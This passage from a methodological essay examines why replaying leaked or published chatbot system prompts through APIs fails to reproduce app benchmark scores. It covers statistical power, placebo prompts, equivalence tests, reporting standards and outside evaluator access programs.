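The oddest result is for GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test. It scored 88.3% through the bare API, 63.0% in the replay and 91.3% in ChatGPT. Adding the prompt lowered its API score by the equivalent of about 24 of the test's 93 questions. The other four systems also scored lower with a prompt, but only by 1.9 to 4.5 points.

ChatGPT's actual system prompt is unlikely to cause such a drop, since the app scored highest of the three. The replay must have differed from the app in some important way, and there are several possible differences.

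The question may be worded differently in the replays and the main runs. A HellaSwag item contains ten completed scenarios, followed by an unfinished one with four possible endings, and a chatbot may not infer that it has to pick one. Wang and colleagues therefore added an instruction to answer with a single letter, and replaced the runs they had collected without it. GPT 5.3's main runs date from 24 May, more than two months after those for Claude Opus and Gemini, so they are probably replacements. If the replays are older than these runs, they may lack the instruction. The paper says the instruction applies to all API and app prompts, but gives no dates for the replays.

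GPT 5.4 with reasoning off also scored differently on HellaSwag in two batches of API runs, with 81.7% in one and between 85.5% and 87.1% in the other. The second batch varied the sampling settings, but its scores changed so little between settings that sampling is unlikely to explain the difference.

Scoring could also contribute. Wang and colleagues used a small model to extract the chosen letter from each answer, and they excluded answers without a clear choice. Their instructions to this model give "The correct order is D, C, A, B" as an example of an answer to exclude, so some chatbots had probably tried to put the four endings in order. If GPT 5.3 did this often in the replay, the 63% may describe only the answers that remained. The paper reports the number of scorable answers for the API and the apps, but not for the replays.

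The circulated prompt may have confused the model. Leaked ChatGPT prompts contain long instructions about tools, and a model without those tools might respond strangely to a terse quiz question. The model may also have changed between the bare runs and the replay, because the API name for GPT 5.3 was an alias. Reading the replay's wrong answers would probably be the quickest way to distinguish these explanations. Running the 93 questions again with and without the single-letter instruction would directly test whether the prompt confused the model.

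### Temperature, top-p and reasoning

Wang and colleagues also tested whether changing the API's settings could reproduce the apps' scores. They ran BBQ and HellaSwag on four models (GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). They changed one setting at a time and ran each version three times.

They tried sampling temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.7 and top-p values of 0.9 and 0.95, with reasoning off. None of the eight combinations showed a significant effect on accuracy. The best and worst settings differed by 0.9 points on average and by 1.6 at most, while the average gap between the app and the API for these models and benchmarks was 2.4 points.

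This is to be expected on easy multiple-choice questions. If a model gives the right answer almost every time, sampling the most likely answer more often changes little. Temperature may still matter for the length, tone or content of longer answers.

For reasoning, they compared three levels of effort or three token budgets. The only significant effect was on GPT 5.4's HellaSwag score, which rose from 92.1% at low effort to 94.4% at high effort. Claude Sonnet's HellaSwag scores varied more, from 90.3% to 94.6%, but its repeated runs also varied more, so the differences could be chance.

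These tests compare levels of reasoning with one another, so they miss the larger effect of turning reasoning on at all. The table gives the range of scores across the settings that they tried:

| System and benchmark | API, reasoning off | API, reasoning on | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBQ | 87.7–88.7 | 91.6–92.3 | 84.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HellaSwag | 91.6–92.3 | 87.5–88.9 | 89.2 |
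| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BBQ | 93.8–94.1 | 94.3–94.6 | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, HellaSwag | 95.3–95.7 | 90.3–94.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT 5.4, BBQ | 90.2–91.5 | 91.5–92.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT 5.4, HellaSwag | 85.5–87.1 | 92.1–94.4 | 94.0 |

Haiku's scores show why no single setting can explain the gap. Its app score on HellaSwag is close to the API's score with reasoning on, which by itself might suggest that the app used reasoning. But reasoning raises Haiku's score on BBQ, where the app scored lower than the API did under any setting. Gemini's app also scored lower on BBQ, at about 91% in both of its modes, while the API scored at least 93.7% under all eight settings.

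The sweeps leave out sycophancy and WinoGrande, which had the largest gaps, and test no temperature above 0.7 except the default. With three runs per setting, they could easily miss an effect of 1 or 2 points.

### Why a gap can remain after a replay

Wang and colleagues argue that if matching the available settings does not close the gap, the gap must come from parts of the system that outside researchers cannot control. This would follow if the replayed prompts were accurate. They acknowledge that the prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and they do not say which versions they used.

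The Claude replays partly test this explanation. Anthropic had published a core prompt for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the app chats in the audit had tools turned off, which is roughly the condition the published prompt covers. If inaccurate prompts were the main problem, the replays should have worked best for Claude, but they worked better for GPT 5.4, whose prompt OpenAI has never published. Adding the prompt moved GPT 5.4 closer to the app on eight of nine benchmarks, Sonnet on six, and Opus on three. This is evidence against inaccurate prompts as the whole explanation, unless the Claude replays used a longer leaked text instead of the official one.

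A longer text could have created a different problem, because it would have described tools, such as search and file creation, that Wang and colleagues turned off in ChatGPT and Claude and left out of their API requests. The replayed prompt may therefore have been the only place those tools appeared in the model's input.

GPT 5.4's result on WinoGrande suggests that the app and the API differ in the model or its servers. Adding the prompt lowered the API score by 1.4 points, which still left it 17.6 points above the app's. A missing instruction seems unlikely to make a model so much worse at choosing which of two words fits a sentence. It is more plausible that the app used a different checkpoint or that a fault affected some of its runs, and no prompt could compensate for either.

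The causes may also interact. The audit tested prompts with the default settings and tested other settings without prompts, but never combined the two. If an app combines a long prompt with a low level of reasoning, the effect could be larger than the sum of the separate effects. These prompts did not reproduce the apps' scores when sent to these API models with default settings, but the apps' real prompts could still cause much of the gap.

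### Developers' own tests with and without a prompt

AI companies can avoid inaccurate prompts because they have the originals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports many safety tests twice, once through the API without a system prompt and once with a near-final version of the app's prompt. Anthropic labels the second condition Claude.ai but leaves out the additional safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time checks on conversations. The second condition is therefore closer to a replay than to the app people use.

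| Test | Opus 5, no prompt | Opus 5, app prompt | Fable 5, no prompt | Fable 5, app prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 96.3% | 98.5% | 96.9% | 98.5% |
| Refusals of benign requests | 0.09% | 0.47% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Child safety, appropriate conversations | 86% | 99% | 88% | 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm, appropriate conversations | 69% | 90% | 58% | 96% |
| Election integrity, appropriate conversations | 91% | 91% | 88% | 91% |

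The largest effect was in conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which another Claude model played the user over several turns. For Opus 5, part of the rise from 69% to 90% could come from reasoning, because the 69% API figure combines runs with reasoning on and off, while the 90% figure, with the app's prompt, includes only runs with reasoning on. Fable 5 always reasons, so this difference does not affect its rise from 58% to 96%.

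The prompt also changed which model looked safest. Among the four models tested with and without it, Fable 5 had the lowest rate of appropriate conversations about suicide without the prompt and the highest with it. Its last-place ranking is uncertain because its score without the prompt has a margin of error of 14 points either way. Even so, a developer who compared only the API scores without the prompt could easily have chosen a different model.

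The prompt's effect depends on the subject. It made no difference to Opus 5's overall score on election integrity. It made both models refuse harmless requests more often, though still less than 0.5% of the time.

Tests without a prompt are still useful for studying the model. In an earlier account of its work on user wellbeing, Anthropic says it ran its suicide and self-harm evaluations of Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 without Claude's system prompt to see the models' underlying tendencies more clearly. If the app's prompt helped these models as much as it later helped Opus 5, the published figures understated the app's safety.

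Problems arise when a comparison mixes the two conditions. For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair written from two opposing political viewpoints. A Claude model then judged whether the two answers in a pair were equally helpful:

| Model | System prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
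| Grok 4 | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude app | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude app | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Its own | 66% |

Anthropic had recently added instructions on political even-handedness to Claude's prompt, and writes that system prompts can "appreciably influence" the result. Claude's lead of five or six points over GPT-5 therefore comes from comparing a model with such instructions to a model without them, and is weak evidence of how Claude's app compares with ChatGPT. Anthropic used the public prompts available, so this was probably the best comparison it could make from outside.

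The 96% for Grok 4 is one of the few published results from replaying a 2025 Grok prompt. Anthropic did not report a score for Grok 4 without the prompt or for the Grok app, so the figure doesn't show what the prompt contributed or whether the replay matched the app. Kröger and Barkett's experiments with Grok 4's published prompt have the same limitation, because they compared versions of the prompt with each other.

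Developers also leave out parts of their own apps when they evaluate them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* bases its evaluation on realistic ChatGPT conversations but excludes behavior tied to web search, because separate systems find and select the sources. A user who asks about a current political dispute may well get an answer based on a search.

### A copy of Amazon's Rufus

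*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) compares a replay with the real product in much more detail than most studies do. The researchers tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, by typing 720 questions into the Amazon app. They also built a copy from a prompt on GitHub, which the person who posted it claimed to have extracted from Rufus. They could not verify the prompt. Rufus runs on Amazon's own model, so they ran the copy on GPT-4o mini at a temperature of 0.

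An answer counted as unsure if the chatbot asked for clarification or claimed not to have some information. Rufus and the copy agreed on more than 90% of identical questions. Both also gave worse service to people who wrote in minority dialects of English.

The agreement is less impressive if unsure answers are rare. Two chatbots that each give an unsure answer 5% of the time, independently of each other, would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A better measure would be how often the copy gave an unsure answer to the questions where Rufus did.

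The copy had no access to Amazon's products, so Harvey and colleagues did not score whether its answers were correct and could not have used it to find the most specific problem in the audit. When a question about a product contained the verb "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases. When the question left out the verb, as is common in African American and Singaporean English, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering in 25 of 36 cases.

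Harvey and colleagues recommend a copy only when testing the real chatbot is impractical and the auditor knows both the underlying model and the system prompt. Researchers should also not judge a copy on anything that a component missing from it is meant to control. Khanmigo, a tutoring chatbot from Khan Academy, uses a calculator for arithmetic, so a copy without one would make mistakes that students never see. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that Rufus is a poor candidate by their own criteria and present their copy as a demonstration. They also advise auditors to put some of the questions to the real chatbot by hand, as they did to obtain the 90% figure.

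### What one line of a prompt does

A replay is better suited to testing what part of a prompt does. If two sets of API calls differ only in one sentence, any difference in the outputs beyond chance is that sentence's effect on that model. The researcher does not need to know the app's checkpoint, tools or filters. Harvey and colleagues suggest using copies this way, changing one component at a time.

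Disordered eating is a good subject for such a test. Anthropic found that Opus 5 gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of single risky requests about it without a system prompt and 0.3% with the app's prompt. Some of the unsafe answers contained personal numerical targets. In the April prompt for Opus 4.7, Anthropic bars specific numbers for diet or exercise if a user shows signs of disordered eating. If the Opus 5 prompt has the same rule, a researcher could replay the prompt with and without it. If the rule accounts for the entire improvement, 500 answers under each version should include about 16 unsafe ones without the rule and about 2 with it.

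If removing the rule makes no difference, the rule may still work by itself, because other parts of the prompt may have the same effect. Anthropic also asks Claude, in more general terms, to avoid encouraging unhealthy approaches to eating. Removing the rule from the full prompt shows only what it adds to the other instructions. Adding it to an otherwise empty system prompt would show whether it works alone.

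Neither experiment shows that the rule has the same effect on people who use the app, where the model may also receive tool instructions, memories or a reminder. Testing that requires answers from the app. A prompt can clearly change the API model's behavior and still make the replay less like the app, as happened when Claude Opus became less sycophantic in Wang and colleagues' replay.

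## Designing and reporting a reconstructed condition

How closely an experiment has to resemble an app depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Five conditions, from a bare API call to a regular user's account, cover most purposes:

| Condition | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Bare API | This API model, with an empty system field and these settings, behaved this way on these dates |
| API with the core prompt | Adding this text changes the API model's behavior by this much |
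| API with the full leaked prompt and tools | The API model behaves this way when its context resembles the app's |
| App with a fresh account | A new user on this plan, in this place and on these dates, would have gotten answers like these |
| App with real users' histories | These users got these answers |

The claim about the core prompt also requires results from the bare API for comparison. The last claim extends to other users only if the researcher samples them properly and collects several answers from each.

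The three API conditions may not fall in the expected order, because a leaked prompt that contains errors or instructions for missing tools can make the API model behave less like the app. Researchers should judge a reconstruction by how well its answers match the app's, not by how much of the app's prompt it includes. A company that builds its own product on the API needs the bare condition rather than a close match, because its customers will never encounter the app's prompt.

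In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "abstraction error" to mean treating one part of a system as if it were the whole. Presenting a bare API result as a finding about ChatGPT is such an error. They warn that it can happen even when the checkpoint is the same, since a company may swap a classifier or change the routing for some users at certain times of day.

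### Crossing the prompt with the surface

Ideally, a researcher would test both the app and the API, with and without the app's system prompt. Nobody outside the company can remove that prompt from the app, but a researcher can add text to the user's message in either.

Suppose a leaked prompt tells the model not to end its answers with offers of further help. The researcher puts either this instruction or a neutral sentence of the same length before each question, and counts the answers that end with an offer. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

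| Text before the question | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentence | 40% | 12% |
| Leaked instruction | 10% | 10% |

The instruction lowers the rate by 30 points through the API but by only 2 in the app. The app's prompt may already contain the instruction, but the same pattern would appear if the app used a different checkpoint that rarely offers further help, so the result does not prove that the leak is accurate. If the app's rate had instead fallen from 40% to 10%, that would have meant that its prompt probably lacked the instruction or that the model was not following it.

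Because this comparison is a difference between two differences, detecting an effect of a given size takes about twice as many answers in each of its four cells as in each condition of a simple two-condition comparison. It also works only for short texts, since an app may turn a long pasted prompt into an attachment.

### The placebo prompt

The neutral sentence in that example is a placebo. A replay of a whole prompt needs one too, because any long text in the system field may change a model's answers. A good placebo has the same number of tokens as the real prompt, uses similar headings and tags, and gives instructions unrelated to the behavior under study. For a test of sycophancy, it could be a set of rules for advising people on fruit trees. The date and the model's name should be the same in both texts.

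Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model sides with the user in 20% of disputes through the bare API, 26% with the placebo and 35% with the core prompt. Adding a long text then accounts for 6 points of the 15-point increase, and the content of the core prompt accounts for the other 9. Without the placebo, the researcher would have attributed all 15 to the content. A placebo's content can also have an effect (rules about gardening might make the model gentler), so it is better to use two or three placebos on different subjects.

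### How many answers a comparison takes

Suppose an API model answers 88.0% of questions correctly and the app 84.6%. The gap of 3.4 points equals the average in the 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues. For 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap) at the 5% significance level, each condition needs this many independent answers:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The result is 7.85 × 0.2359 / 0.001156, or about 1,600. Halving the gap between the accuracies would make this number about four times as large.

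This formula assumes that the two conditions get different questions. Giving both the same questions usually reduces the number, because a question that both get right, or both get wrong, contributes nothing to the gap. If d is the gap and D is the share of questions on which exactly one condition is right, the number of questions is

n = 7.85 · (D − d²) / d²

Suppose only the API is right on 5.7% of questions and only the app is right on 2.3%. D is then 8%, and about 540 questions are enough. If the two conditions' mistakes were unrelated, D would be 23.7% and the researcher would again need 1,600 questions. Pairing therefore helps only when both conditions tend to miss the same questions.

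Pairs should also be close together in time, as they were in Wang and colleagues' audit, in case the company changes something during the study.

A researcher with 320 questions might try to reach 1,600 answers by asking each one five times. These answers are not independent. If two runs of a question agree 97% of the time, randomness within questions contributes 0.015 to a total variance of 0.106, so the correlation between runs, ρ, is 1 − 0.015/0.106, or about 0.86. With k runs of each of n questions, the number of independent answers that would give the same precision is

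nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For 320 questions and five runs, this is about 360.

Repeated runs help somewhat more in a paired comparison, where they average out part of the random disagreement. In the example with 540 questions, suppose repeated runs agree 97% of the time through the API and 95% in the app. Five runs per question would reduce the number of questions to about 320 but would require about 1,600 answers per condition instead of 540. Even with unlimited runs, the study would need about 260 questions. New questions are therefore a better use of a limited budget, unless the researcher wants to measure consistency or has no more questions.

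### Showing that a replay matches

An equivalence test can establish that a replay matches an app to within a margin the researcher sets in advance. As with test-retest agreement in the 2026 audit, finding no significant difference does not establish a match. Two one-sided tests check whether the data rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. Both tests are significant at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

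The margin should depend on the purpose of the study. If a researcher wants to know which of two apps is better and expects them to differ by 6 points, a margin of 2 points would be reasonable, because errors of up to 2 points in each replay could not reverse the order. The same margin would be too wide for a study of harmful answers that occur 1% of the time.

Showing that a replay is equivalent to the app can take thousands of questions. If the two have the same true score but disagree on 8% of questions, an equivalence test needs about 1,700 questions to reach 80% power with a margin of 2 percentage points, and about 6,850 with a margin of 1 point.

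A difference can also be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. With 5,000 questions, the same 8% disagreement and a gap of 1 point, the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8, so the replay and the app differ, but by less than 2 points. Papers should report the share of questions on which the two disagree as well as the gap, because two systems can have the same score and make different mistakes.

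### Calibrating a large API sample with a small app sample

App answers are slow to collect, so a large study may have to rely mostly on the API. A small app sample can correct the result:

estimated app score = R + (A − R′)

R is the replay's score on a large set of questions. A and R′ are the app's and the replay's scores on a smaller set that both answer. The researcher has to draw the two sets at random from the same pool, or the correction may not apply to the larger set.

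Suppose the replay answers 5,000 questions, and both the replay and the app answer another 300. With the accuracies and the 8% disagreement used above, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 300 app answers alone. Without the replay, the researcher would need about 160 more app answers to reach the same precision. If the replay and the app disagreed on only 4% of questions, the replay would save the researcher from collecting about 565. With disagreement above roughly 13%, the correction adds so much noise that the 300 app answers alone would give a more precise estimate.

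The number of app answers that a replay saves researchers from collecting is a practical measure of its quality. A prompt that brings the API model's average score closer to the app's may save none if it does so by making the model fail on questions other than the ones the app fails on.

The correction applies only to the questions, account type and dates in the sample. Kirgis and colleagues saw behavior under one API name reverse within two months, so a calibration may be useless a few months later.

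### What a paper should report

Someone who wants to repeat or check a replay needs at least this information:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompt text | The complete text as sent, in a separate file |
| Hash | A SHA-256 hash of that file |
| Source | Official page, public leak or own extraction, with the method |
| Capture date | When someone copied the text, and any date that it carries |
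| Filled variables | The date, feature switches and anything else inserted |
| Tools | Full definitions, which tools worked, and what any dummies returned |
| Model identifier | The exact API name, whether it is an alias, and the name shown in the app |
| Settings | Reasoning, sampling and length limits, including those left at the default |
| Account type | Plan, country, memory and personalization settings, and type of chat |
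| Collection window | First and last day for each condition, with known updates in between |
| Lost answers | Blocks, errors and unscorable answers, counted by condition |

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character, even a backslash or a line break, gives a different code, so two researchers can compare hashes to check that they sent identical text. If a journal won't reprint a leaked prompt, readers can still check their own copies against the hash. The hash does not show that the company ever used the text.

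Pu and colleagues document their collection window well. They gathered their main answers from 1 to 22 April 2026, after the latest GPT-5.3 Instant update on 16 March and before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. They also give the exact web search settings and state that they left other parameters at their defaults, which a later reader can look up by date if the company documented them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and success criteria before any results are available. For a replay, the researcher should also register the prompt version, the placebo and the equivalence margin. Otherwise, someone with three leaked versions could try all of them and report only the one that matched.

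They also want audit findings to list the conditions they depend on and to lapse when those conditions change. A paper could do the same by stating, for example, that its result covers one version of the core prompt and needs retesting once Anthropic replaces that version.

### Research access to the app

Many of these complications exist because researchers cannot call the app from a script. Outsiders can't currently test OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations at scale, for example. Kirgis and colleagues ask companies for API endpoints that stay as close as possible to the chat interface. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require such access for consumer health chatbots, because they think independent researchers cannot solve the problem themselves.

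An endpoint that copied the whole app would show how the app behaves but not why. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers also need to be able to change specific layers, so that they can distinguish the effects of a new checkpoint from those of revised instructions. If each of nine layers had two settings, testing every combination would take 512 conditions. Changing one layer at a time would take ten, but would miss interactions between layers.

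In *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) illustrate such interactions with an invented mental health chatbot. A user writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The memory function adds recent messages about deadlines, which activate the workplace counseling guidelines, and the safety filter then treats the case as possible burnout. Each part may work as intended, but testing any one of them would not predict the escalation. Neumann and Singh therefore call for audits of whole systems to complement tests of models.

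Security is the most obvious objection. A switch that turned off safety classifiers would be valuable to attackers, so a company could limit it to vetted researchers. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of access in the lowest of their four levels of audit, which typically lasts a few weeks to a few months. They roughly estimate that an audit at this level costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, auditors also verify that the model they test is the one users get, for $1 million or more. Few academic groups could pay for either, but a shared endpoint would spread the cost over many studies.

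Companies could also mislead researchers by giving them an endpoint that behaves better than the system the public gets. A small sample of responses from the public app, collected without notice, would be a useful but incomplete check. Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on whether outsiders can reliably detect changes to system prompts or classifiers.

A company that sees the test questions can train on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes two responses: evaluations in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, and a benchmark with reserve prompts that its operators can rotate in. Only rotation would help with tests run through an ordinary app, because the app sends every question to the company.

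### Publishing prompts automatically

The automatic updates that Willison urged on xAI would suit other companies too. A company that wanted to keep the wording secret could have its software publish only a dated hash of each new prompt. An auditor who later received the text could confirm that it matched the hash. Brundage and colleagues propose similar cryptographic commitments for entire AI systems. However, a commitment is useful only if the auditor can also verify that the company deployed what it committed to.

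Neumann and Singh list as a research question whether exposing guardrails would make attacks easier. This concern is stronger for classifier thresholds than for system prompts, because users already extract many of the prompts. Keeping a prompt secret probably hinders careful researchers, who need the exact wording, more than attackers, who can make do with an approximate copy.

Even if companies published their prompts, it would remain unclear whether researchers may automate the app. Wang and colleagues released their browser tool with guidance on rate limits and applicable terms, and warned that others who use it may face legal barriers. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbors that would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. Companies could promise this protection immediately, as many already do for people who report security flaws. It would need conditions,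 such as responsible disclosure, so that attackers could not claim it by calling themselves researchers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to give selected organizations internal access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction. Evaluators in the lowest tier of access need Anthropic's approval to publish.

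OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI connects the program to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Under Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

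Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have very narrow assignments and no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

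These programs could help match an app to an API, but that is not their stated purpose. OpenAI's assessors are studying training, monitoring and whether models work against their developers' intentions. Some of them have access to checkpoints and source code, so they could presumably find out whether ChatGPT and an API name use the same weights, but none of the four announced assignments includes that question.
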